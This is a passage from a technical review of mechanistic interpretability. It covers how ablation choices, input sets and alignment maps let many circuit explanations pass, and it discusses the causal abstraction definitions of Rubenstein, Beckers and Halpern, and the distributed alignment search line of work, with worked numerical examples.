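If the published scores are exact, the published results alone are enough to show that some of these twelve mappings fail under a slightly larger family. The paper does not include this calculation. Call the three units of the first hidden layer a, b and c. Two of the mappings for "not both, and at least one" place "not both" at c. One places "at least one" at a, and the other places it at b. Consider the state in which a and c have the values they take on input (1, 0), and b has the value it takes on (0, 0).

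- We can reach this state by running the network on (1, 0) and copying b from a run on (0, 0). The b-mapping predicts an output of 0, because "at least one" is now false. This is a one-variable interchange, which the b-mapping passes, so the network does output 0.
- We can also reach it by running the network on (0, 0) and copying both a and c from a run on (1, 0). The a-mapping predicts an output of 1, because both steps are now true. The network outputs 0, so the a-mapping fails.

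The same argument with a and b swapped shows that the b-mapping also fails, as do the two relabelled versions. At least four of the twelve mappings therefore fail once we can interchange two variables at the same time.

A simple network with this behaviour has a = b = ReLU(1 − x − y), c = ReLU(x + y) and o = 2 − a − b − c, and outputs 1 when o is greater than 0.5. Both mappings pass every one-variable interchange. In the state described above, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, so o = 0, but the a-mapping predicts an output of 1 and fails. If a and b swap values, o is still 0, and the b-mapping fails instead. An explanation that maps "at least one" to a and b together also passes the two-variable interchanges. The a-mapping and the b-mapping tied because the one-variable tests were weak, and the better explanation describes the redundancy between a and b.

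Nobody appears to have repeated the full enumeration under a richer family of interventions, so we do not know how many of the 85 circuits or 159 mappings would remain. We also cannot infer from the counts how much of the multiplicity is degeneracy. The counts do show that the field's usual tests seldom single out one explanation, even when a program has examined thousands of candidates.

The closest thing to a recount under a stricter test is a study of image classifiers. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits by removing components for as long as the output stayed within a set tolerance, replacing each removed component's value with zero or with its average. They then checked whether each circuit stayed within tolerance for every value the removed components can take over a continuous range of inputs. For this they used a verification program,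 which can prove a bound over the whole range instead of sampling from it. Across four datasets, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found with averages. Searching with the stricter test from the start gave circuits of about the same size, all of which passed. Hadad and colleagues do not count how many different circuits pass for the same network and task, so more than one may still pass the stricter test. The test also varies only the components outside the circuit.

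### How the ablation method changes the verdict in language models

Nobody can enumerate the circuits in a language model, so researchers test whichever circuit a search method returns. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's score can change substantially with the ablation method, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) recounts. A circuit can also pass one test without fully passing a stricter one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits that work when averages replace the values of components outside the circuit, but that do not fully pass causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other inputs.

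The ablation method also affects which components a search finds. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, the attention heads that take over when others fail, in GPT-2 small. It scores each method by the chance that it ranks a true backup head above another head, where guessing scores 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60 when the replacement values were zeros and 0.75 when they were averages. A method that ablates heads in combination scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under four kinds of ablation, so testing combinations mattered more for finding backups than the choice of replacement value.

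Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if ablating it changes the model's output by less than a threshold. They used the same two-person task as Sun and Toneva, in which the model must identify who receives something. They varied the order in which ACDC considers attention heads within a layer, which is normally arbitrary. At the same threshold, the circuits were fairly stable when ACDC replaced values with those from another input. They averaged 353 connections, and 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in any run appeared in every run. The circuits were very unstable when ACDC used zeros instead, averaging 2,195 connections, with only 302 of 6,951 appearing in every run. Accuracy was similar under the two kinds of ablation, at 91% and 88% respectively.

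### How the choice of inputs changes the circuit

Many search methods score each connection on a set of examples, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this procedure treats every example as an instance of the same computation and can return only one circuit, even if the model uses several.

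Chen and colleagues found a case in which pooling the examples changed the conclusion. Three connections seemed indispensable to the two-person task, because searches that excluded them found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. The task's sentences come in two patterns that differ in the order of the names. When Chen and colleagues searched separately for each pattern, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three connections. The connections seemed indispensable only when a single circuit had to handle both patterns.

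Even for a fixed task, researchers must choose which examples to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this choice affects EAP-IG. This method estimates each connection's effect from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes, so it doesn't need a separate intervention for every connection. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the two-person task, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year. For each dataset, they drew 100 new samples from its examples, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each sample.

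The Jaccard index measures the similarity of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. It averaged 0.56 across the resampled datasets, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the connections' exactly measured effects typically varied between inputs by about half their average size. Gradient estimates of the effects varied more, often by more than their average size.

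Settings that researchers rarely justify had large effects as well. On the task with years, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs. The strength of the intervention also mattered. When the experimenters corrupted prompts in GPT-2 small with random noise at levels from 0.01 to 5, the overlap between circuits varied most at a level of about 0.2.

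This is good evidence that a single run of EAP-IG is unreliable, but it does not show that many explanations pass. On the two-person task, the seven circuits found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with different settings disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of inputs, so they are not examples of different explanations that all pass the test. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard similarly note that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but may also come from small samples or poor approximations. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8.

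### Comparing circuits by their connections and by what they do

Two circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew the words from one of four bands of training-data frequency, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times on each model in each of these five conditions, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

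Circuits from the same band had average Jaccard indices of 0.39 to 0.79, depending on the model, compared with 0.37 to 0.76 for circuits from different bands. The band made a small, statistically reliable difference in every model, but even repeating the search within one band changed many connections.

The differences between the circuits had little effect on performance. Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added those that ACDC had selected for only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections selected in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared connections and the full circuits.

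Makou and colleagues also copied the model's whole internal state at the final word from a run on words from one band into a run on words from another. At the best layer, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, whether or not the bands matched. This is weak evidence that the bands share a mechanism, because the best layer was the last or close to it in most of these models, and a state copied so late already contains the answer. The output would follow that state even if the two bands had used different mechanisms to produce it.

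A control experiment makes the transfer results more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. The same procedure did find a difference in these networks. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule.

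In the main experiment, the circuit's own band still had a small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 when other connections carried values from a corrupted prompt. The advantage vanished when they carried zeros and was not statistically significant when they carried averages, so Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method. The results only partly support this. With zeros, the circuits of the three largest models hardly worked, so accuracy was too low for much of an advantage to appear. With averages, the estimated advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, two to four times as large as with corrupted-prompt values, but too variable to be significant. There may still be a small real difference between the bands.

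Whether a circuit passes also depends on what counts as part of it. Many studies select individual connections but test the circuit with every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected. Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. For the common core in the largest model, accuracy was about 0.12 with only the selected connections and about 0.97 with all the outgoing ones. A researcher using the looser test would conclude that the core is a nearly complete explanation. The looser test also hides ties between circuits that select different connections from the same components, because it treats them as the same circuit.

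Makou and colleagues consider three reasons why circuits may differ: the search is unstable, several small circuits perform the same function, or the model contains several independent pathways (redundancy). They conclude that their results directly support the first two but are only consistent with the third. They write that showing redundancy would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

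Chen and colleagues searched for a second circuit in GPT-2 while penalising any overlap with the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, roughly twice the number expected by chance (about 46). Each performs the two-person task with 100% accuracy when every other connection is set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms are present and active in the normal model.

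If the two circuits were independent pathways, like the two copies of X, deleting one should leave the other working. Yet when Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. The remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or connections outside it, which carried zeros when it ran alone, now interfere with it. Deleting only the first circuit's unshared connections would help distinguish these possibilities.

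## Which interventions a theory of abstraction allows

Chen and colleagues' two circuits score equally when every other connection carries zeros, but other interventions might give them different scores. The definition of a circuit does not specify which interventions should count. The same problem arises in the mathematical theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simpler causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. The theory's definitions differ largely in how freely they let a researcher choose the permitted interventions.

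### Two maps chosen separately

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attach a set of permitted interventions to each causal model, which need not include every possible intervention. One of their examples is a room with a window and two light bulbs, where someone can remove the bulbs but cannot reach the switch. The permitted interventions are then to do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both.

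To compare a detailed model with a simpler one, they use two maps. The alignment map τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler model. The intervention map ω turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into a permitted intervention on the simpler model. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

distribution of τ(state of the detailed model after i) = distribution of the simpler model's state after ω(i)

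On the left, we carry out the intervention in the detailed model and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and carry it out in the simpler model. Both routes must give the same probabilities.

The researcher chooses τ and ω separately, but ω has to meet two conditions. Every permitted intervention on the simpler model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model. And if one intervention extends another by fixing further variables, the corresponding interventions must keep that order. Suppose two variables always sum to 0 when nobody intervenes. Without the second condition, a researcher could make the strange choice of pairing "do nothing" in the detailed model with "set the sum to 0" in the simpler one, and the probabilities would match.

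Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol as an example of a failed transformation. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind the diet raises. The contradiction appears only if the permitted interventions include both kinds of diet. If every trial had changed only LDL, a model with only total cholesterol would have been consistent with the results.

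Rubenstein and colleagues' positive examples also depend on the family of permitted interventions. In one, the detailed model has many causes and many effects, and the simpler model has only their averages. The permitted interventions set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. Setting a single cause would shift the average cause without fixing its value, and no intervention in the simpler model does that. Rubenstein and colleagues state that their examples would no longer be exact if they allowed larger sets of interventions.

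### What the free choices can hide

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition accepts pairs of models that differ in essential ways, because a convenient choice of either probability distribution or intervention map can hide a difference. They then remove the freedom to choose each, one at a time.

Their first example uses two unrelated models, which could be a network that adds numbers and a model of the weather. Each model has a single possible input, and the only permitted intervention is "do nothing". If τ sends every state of the first model to the only state the second model takes, the second model is an exact transformation of the first. The same construction in reverse makes the first an exact transformation of the second.

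The first repair, the uniform transformation, requires the simpler model to match the detailed one for every probability distribution over the detailed model's inputs, given a suitable distribution over the simpler model's inputs. Beckers and Halpern prove that, at least for a countable permitted family, this is equivalent to matching input by input, meaning that each input of the detailed model has a corresponding input of the simpler model, and the two routes agree on that pair under every permitted intervention. A researcher can no longer hide a failure by assigning zero probability to the inputs where it occurs, but can still freely choose the alignment map, the intervention map and the permitted family.

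Beckers and Halpern write that this repair excludes the two unrelated models, but by their definition it does not. If τ maps every state of the first model to the same state of the second, we can pair every input of the first with the single input that produces that state in the second, and the models match perfectly. Only the next step excludes them, by requiring τ to reach every state of the simpler model.

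A second pair of models shows that a free intervention map can make models with different causal structures count as transformations of each other. Both models have two binary variables, X₁ and X₂. X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, and the two are independent in the second. The permitted interventions set X₁ to 0 or 1 in the first model, and set both variables to 0 or both to 1 in the second. Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω pair "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0. Paired interventions produce the same state, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

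Neither family includes "do nothing". Beckers and Halpern do not work out what would happen if both included it, but the change would help only in part. The copying model would no longer count as an abstraction of the independent one, because it can't produce the state (0, 1) and the independent model can. But the independent model, which lacks the causal link, would still count as an abstraction of the copying model, because we can give its two variables equal inputs.

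### Letting the alignment map fix the intervention map

If τ leaves every state unchanged, pairing "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1" is hard to justify. In the next definition, τ-abstraction, the researcher therefore no longer chooses ω. To find the counterpart of an intervention, we list all the detailed states that are compatible with it, whether or not any input produces them, and translate each with τ. There are three cases:

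- If the translated states are exactly those in which certain variables of the simpler model have certain values, the counterpart is to set those variables to those values.
- If they are all the states of the simpler model, the counterpart is to do nothing.
- If they are any other set, the intervention has no counterpart, and the permitted family can't include it.

Under this rule, the N-explanation of the two-copy network made no prediction about setting only A to 1. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the rule pairs "set X₁ to 1" in one model with the same intervention in the other. The models then give different results for X₂, so neither is an abstraction of the other.

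The definition also requires τ to reach every state of the simpler model. Otherwise someone could add a switch to the simpler model, have τ always set it to on, and give the model arbitrary behaviour for when it is off. The alignment map is still a free choice, as is the set of permitted interventions, provided each has a counterpart.

Beckers and Halpern's voting example shows why some interventions must be excluded. A detailed model describes 99 voters who each vote for or against a proposition, two advertisements that the campaign may run, and the total vote in favour. A simpler model divides the voters into three groups of 33 whose members respond alike to advertisements, and records only the number of yes votes in each group and which side won. The permitted interventions set whether each advertisement runs.

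Suppose a researcher also wants to make voter 3 vote yes. The first group's total can then be anything from 1 to 33. No intervention on the simpler model corresponds to this one, because each either fixes the total at one number or leaves all 34 values possible. The simpler model also lacks the information needed to predict the effect. If the group had 20 yes votes before the intervention, it has 20 or 21 afterwards, depending on how voter 3 was going to vote. Any summary by group totals must therefore exclude interventions on single voters, but it can include interventions that set every vote in a group, because these fix the total.

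The restriction also allows more than one way of grouping the voters, which the paper does not discuss. If the campaign can change only the advertisements, any other division of the voters into three groups of 33 also gives a τ-abstraction, because each group's total is still a function of the advertisements and the voters' dispositions. This is harmless here because all of these summaries are correct, though a campaign manager will have more use for groups whose members respond alike.

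### Taking the largest family

Strong abstraction leaves no separate choice of permitted interventions, because the choice of τ determines them. The simpler model must give the right result for every intervention on the detailed model that has a counterpart, and every intervention on the simpler model must be the counterpart of at least one on the detailed model.

This standard is too strict for some useful models. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, and summarise it by its kinetic energy (half the mass times the velocity squared) and its potential energy (9.81 times the mass times the height). In the simpler model, the two energies do not affect each other. An object with a mass of 1 kg, moving at 1 m/s at a height of 1 m, has energies of 0.5 and 9.81 joules. If an intervention sets the mass to 2 kg, every pair of energies is still possible for some velocity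 and height, so by the rule for counterparts the intervention corresponds to doing nothing. The simpler model therefore predicts no change, but both energies double.

Excluding interventions that set only the mass would not be enough. Setting the mass to 2 kg and the velocity to 1 m/s fixes the kinetic energy at 1 joule and lets the potential energy take any value, so it corresponds to setting the kinetic energy. The simpler model then predicts that the potential energy stays at 9.81 joules, but it becomes 19.62. Beckers and Halpern permit only two kinds of intervention, either doing nothing or setting mass, velocity and height together. With these interventions, the simpler model is a τ-abstraction.

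But the smaller family also lets in a rival, as a short calculation of our own shows. Suppose someone claims that kinetic energy causes potential energy, by the equation

potential energy = U × (1 + kinetic energy)

where U is an outside factor. For the object above, U = 9.81 / 1.5 = 6.54, and the equation gives the right potential energy. We can find such a U for any object, so the rival is correct whenever nobody intervenes. It is also correct when someone sets all three variables, because this fixes both energies and leaves nothing to predict. The rival and the original model tie. To separate them, we can stop the object. Setting the velocity to 0 corresponds to setting the kinetic energy to 0, and the potential energy stays at 9.81 joules, as the original model predicts. The rival predicts 6.54. The original model would have survived a larger family than the one Beckers and Halpern gave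 it, and in that family the tie disappears.

Strong abstraction can also fail because an intervention on the simpler model makes no sense. In another of their examples, a simpler model of a 100-by-100 image records the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. These halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. Researchers therefore can't set the first count without restricting the second, but the model works if they set both at once. Beckers and colleagues give a similar case from physics, asking what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.

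A permitted family of interventions may have to exclude doing nothing. Beckers and Halpern summarise three independent binary variables by two: "the first or the third is 1" and "the second or the third is 1". Setting the third variable to 0 corresponds to doing nothing in the simpler model, yet it can change both summaries. They therefore permit only interventions that hold the third variable at 0. The simpler model is then correct, but only for a system in which that variable is held at 0.

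### One group of variables for each variable

Constructive abstraction, the last definition in the sequence, requires the alignment map to assign a separate group of detailed variables to each variable of the simpler model. Geiger and colleagues use this kind of map for neural networks. The energy and image models do not meet this requirement, because mass contributes to both energies in the first and the two halves overlap in the second.

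Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most useful definition in practice, though they think the weaker definitions suit some applications better. They conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive under some minor technical conditions.

A constructive abstraction has to be strong, so the map again determines the permitted family of interventions. In the two-copy network, this means nobody can make {A} pass by leaving out the query "set B to 1", on which it fails. A researcher still chooses the grouping and the function for each group, and a flexible enough choice of functions can itself create equivalences.

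Current interpretability work uses a narrower family of interventions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts a causal model as an abstraction of a language model if the two give the same output under every interchange intervention. These interventions exclude values that no input produces. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) still presents exact transformation as the fundamental notion of compatibility between two causal models.

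### Two inputs that are always equal

All these definitions quantify over inputs as well as interventions, so applying them requires choosing a set of inputs. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows how much can depend on that choice. Its example is a network with two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂. An internal unit, here called C, copies X₁, and the output Y copies C. X₂ has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

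The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables, in which the middle variable copies the input and the output copies the middle variable. The alignment map correctly places the middle variable at C and the output at Y, but incorrectly places the input at X₂. The permitted interventions set C to 0 or 1.

| Input (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Network (C, Y) | Explanation (middle, output) |
|---|---|---|---|
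| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set C to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set C to 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The false explanation, which is based on X₂, passes the tests in the first four rows and the two remaining tests on equal inputs, which set C to the value it already has. The true explanation, based on X₁, passes the same six tests, so they can't distinguish the two. The input (1, 0) in the last row can, because X₂ is 0 and the false explanation therefore predicts an output of 0.

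Testing each of the four inputs with no intervention, with C set to 0 and with C set to 1 gives twelve tests. The false explanation still passes ten of them, because once C is set, it no longer matters which input C was copying.

One commenter objected that an explanation may reasonably apply only to a narrow range of inputs. Models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on specially constructed ones, and researchers want to explain the typical case. On this view, the explanation should state its condition explicitly, here "X₁ = X₂". The post's author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism, even when X₁ = X₂. The explanation would still attribute X₁'s effect to X₂.

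Another commenter made the more general point that no explanation tested on a finite set of inputs is guaranteed to hold beyond them, because one can construct a second network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but considered it a separate issue because the puzzle concerns a mechanism that the explanation gets wrong within the tested range.

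The author's reply is right about the mechanism, but on an interventionist view the difference between X₁ and X₂ is what happens when someone changes one without the other. The statement "X₁ causes the output on the input (1, 1)" means that the output would change if X₁ were 0 and X₂ were still 1. So a researcher may restrict an explanation to equal inputs, but that restriction shouldn't extend to the tests, which still need unequal inputs.

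Strong abstraction separates the two explanations if the model treats X₁ and X₂ as two variables. Suppose the network runs on (1, 1) and the researcher sets X₂ to 0. Under the false alignment map, this corresponds to setting the explanation's input to 0, so the explanation predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1. The false explanation therefore fails even though the range of ordinary inputs has not changed. The puzzle arises because it permits only interventions on the internal unit. However, the author also allows the two inputs to be a single variable with the values (0, 0) and (1, 1). In that version, no state has unequal inputs, so the separating intervention does not exist, and even the strictest definition in the sequence does not distinguish the two explanations.

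The author believes that the puzzle has no easy fix and points to a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction, including the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, but says that the post does not argue for this. The example supports the smaller conclusion that the range of inputs is part of the permitted family, and that a tie on a narrow range may be due to weak tests. Khanzadeh and colleagues' coloured digits were a similar but less tidy case, with hue and digit size correlated instead of always equal.

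### Soft interventions

The interventions discussed so far are called hard interventions because they fix a variable at a constant. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another function of the same causes. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends abstraction to soft interventions, which gives counterparts to some interventions that previously had none.

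In one of their examples, a detailed model adds two binary digits and stores the sum as two bits, while a simpler model stores it as one number from 0 to 3. Setting the lower bit to 1 in the detailed model makes the sum 1 or 3, depending on the inputs. No hard intervention on the simpler model does this, but a soft one does, by replacing the equation "sum = first + second" with "sum = 2 × first × second + 1".

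Soft interventions also change the earlier result for the two-copy network. The N-explanation, which records only how many copies are 1, made no prediction about setting A alone. Now setting A to 1 corresponds to replacing the equation for N with N = 1 + X, since B still copies X. Setting A to 0 corresponds to N = X, and the same holds for B. The explanation then correctly predicts an output of 1 in the first case and X in the second. It ties with {A, B} on all five queries, whereas with hard interventions the two tied only after we removed four of the queries. This application is not in the paper. Soft interventions don't help the voting model in the same way, because the effect of changing voter 3's vote still depends on information that the group totals omit.

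Soft interventions also bring back an ambiguity about which intervention in a simpler model matches one in the detailed model. Massidda and colleagues describe a model with two whole numbers that are never both odd, and a simpler model that records only whether each number is even. An intervention makes a third number equal to the sum of the first two. In the simpler model, this could correspond to "the third is even if the first two have the same parity" or to "the third is even if the first two are both even". The two rules differ only when both numbers are odd, which no input produces. Massidda and colleagues prove that such pairs of rules always leave the intervention map undetermined. They resolve this by requiring the models to agree on every internal state, including those that no input produces. In the example, the models must then agree when both numbers are 1, and only the first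 rule correctly makes the sum even.

### Stating the queries, and fixing what counts as an intervention

In later work, *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) defines consistency separately for each query, or question put to the model, so a simpler model can be an abstraction for some queries and not others. Its example is a drug given in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and only wealthy patients benefit. Among patients who happen to take both doses, 85.3% recover, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A simpler model with only "treated" and "recovered" gives 85.3% for both cases. It is consistent with the detailed model for every question about what happens without intervention, but not for questions about the effect of treatment.

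*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also uses one map where Rubenstein and colleagues need two. Unlike Beckers and Halpern, it keeps probabilities in the definition, because its framework takes probabilities as the basic objects and has no underlying equations to compare.

Researchers have a related freedom outside the mathematics, when they decide whether an action in the world carried out the intended intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. One person holds that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. A colleague makes B equal to 5 and finds that A has changed. The first person replies that the colleague must have intervened on A as well, and accepts the experiment only when A stays the same. If "setting B" means any action that changes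 B and leaves A alone, the prediction is true by definition. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that when researchers use a model's own definition of an intervention to interpret actions in this way, every model that fits the observational data also passes every interventional test.

People can agree on which activations a researcher changed in a neural network and still disagree about which changes count as setting a variable of the explanation. In the XOR network, the p-explanation failed because setting p to 0 on the input (1, 1) left the output at 0. Its defender could reply that BOTH did not really become false, since q was still 1. τ-abstraction rules out this reply, because an alignment map that places BOTH at p already specifies that setting p to 0 makes BOTH false. If BOTH becomes false only when p and q are both 0, the defender has moved BOTH to p and q together and is now defending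 the joint explanation.

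## How more flexible alignment maps create equivalences

In the XOR network, reassigning BOTH to p and q together gave a better explanation, but not every change of alignment map is an improvement. The maps so far mostly assign each variable of the algorithm to a group of whole units. Much recent work also allows maps that assign a variable to a pattern of activity across many units, and uses a program to search for the pattern. This finds structure that unit-by-unit methods miss, but it also lets more explanations pass. If the map can be any invertible function, nearly every algorithm for a task passes on nearly every network.

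### A variable stored across two units

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduce the idea with a network that computes "P and Q" for inputs that are 0 or 1. It has two hidden units,

H₁ = 0.94P − 0.34Q,  H₂ = 0.34P + 0.94Q

and outputs 1 when H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, which means that the hidden layer holds the pair (P, Q) rotated by 20°.

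The proposed algorithm stores P in one variable and Q in another, then outputs 1 if both are 1. Suppose a researcher aligns the first variable with H₁ and copies the value of H₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). Under the algorithm, the output should be 1, because both stored values are now 1. In the network, H₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while H₂ stays at 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the network outputs 0. The alignment fails on this source-base pair, although it passes on the other fifteen.

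A second researcher first rotates the hidden state back by 20°, which gives two coordinates equal to P and Q. Copying the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28. The network then outputs 1. This alignment passes on all sixteen pairs.

Both researchers would describe their test as copying the first variable from (1, 1) into (0, 1), but the first changed one unit and the second changed both, so they performed different interventions on the network. The rotation is invertible, and according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), rewriting a model's state with an invertible function gives an exact transformation of the model, and abstractions carry over to the rewritten version. The rotation changes only which parts of the hidden state a researcher can exchange separately.

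### Searching for the map

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds it by training. The search starts with an arbitrary invertible map φ and improves it in the following steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer in each run.
2. Apply φ to both hidden states to get two lists of new coordinates.
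3. In the base's list, replace the coordinates that stand for the algorithm's variable with those from the source's list. Leave the others alone, including any that the explanation ignores.
4. Apply the inverse of φ to the result, write it into the base run as the new hidden state, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the one the algorithm gives after the corresponding interchange, and adjust φ slightly to make that output more probable.

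Training repeats these steps over many pairs of inputs and changes only φ, not the network or the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues restrict φ to rotations, while *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general version, in which φ can be any trainable invertible function. Researchers usually decide beforehand how many coordinates stand for each variable, but the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

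Training targets only the final output, so it does not test whether the variable's value can be read from the exchanged coordinates. *PLOT* (2026), which scores alignments in the same way, states that such an alignment specifies an intervention, not a function from the network's states to the algorithm's values. A map scores well if its exchanges produce the predicted outputs, regardless of why they do.

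Geiger and colleagues' main test was a task called hierarchical equality. A network receives two pairs of objects, each object a list of random numbers, and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In a network with three layers of 16 units, rotations of the first layer reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. Alignments with whole units reached at most 73%. In the third layer, rotations did no better than guessing (50%). An algorithm that only copies the first object and leaves everything else to the last step stayed between 50% and 53% in every layer of this network.

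Even with rotations, one set of coordinates can support two readings. Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, a language model, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. They found an alignment with 100% IIA for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation, trained to split the same coordinates into separate representations of the two words, scored 98%. They concluded that the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, the same kind of split scored 51%, so the relation was the better reading there.

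### Any algorithm and any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ may be any invertible function. They prove that a perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
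- Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state, in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would make the network choose it outright, without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

Because of the last condition, "any algorithm" means any algorithm for the task that the network solves. The conditions are not strict. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, meet the second condition with probability 1 when their weights are random and their numbers have unlimited precision. The third condition can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, but in practice these models seem able to produce every word.

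This example, which is not from the paper, shows how the proof works using a network with two hidden units. The inputs x and y are 0 or 1, and the hidden units are g = x and h = y. The network outputs 1 when g and h differ by more than 0.5, so it computes XOR. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, BOTH, which is true when both inputs are 1. It outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 and BOTH is false. The hidden layer only copies the inputs, so it does not compute BOTH.

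We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let φ map the hidden state of input number k to the coordinates (k, k). The first coordinate stands for BOTH, which is true when the coordinate is 4, and the second is the spare. If we copy BOTH from (0, 0) into (1, 1), the coordinates become (1, 4), a mixture that no input produces. The inverse of φ must map this mixture to some hidden state, and we can still choose which. The algorithm gives 1 here, because an input is 1 and BOTH is now false, so we choose a hidden state that also gives 1, such as g = 5 and h = 0. Copying BOTH from (1, 1) into (0, 0) produces the coordinates (4, 1), for which the algorithm gives 0, so we map that mixture to g = 5 and h = 5. There are twelve such mixtures, and we assign each an unused hidden state with the right output. The IIA over all sixteen pairs is now 100%.

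The general proof does the same for an infinite list of inputs, one layer at a time. Every coordinate assigns a different number to each ordinary hidden state, so the coordinate assigned to a variable always determines the variable's value, and the spare coordinates preserve everything else. A mixture then contains enough information to determine the algorithm's output, and the third condition ensures that enough unused hidden states produce that output. In effect, the inverse of φ runs the algorithm and selects a hidden state that produces its output, so the perfect score is no evidence that the network computes the variable.

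No rotation or other linear map can do this for the XOR network. With a linear map, copying BOTH from (1, 1) into (0, 0) and copying it the other way shift the hidden state by equal amounts in opposite directions. Both runs start with g equal to h, so the final differences between g and h are the same except for sign. The network gives the same output in both cases, but the algorithm predicts 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

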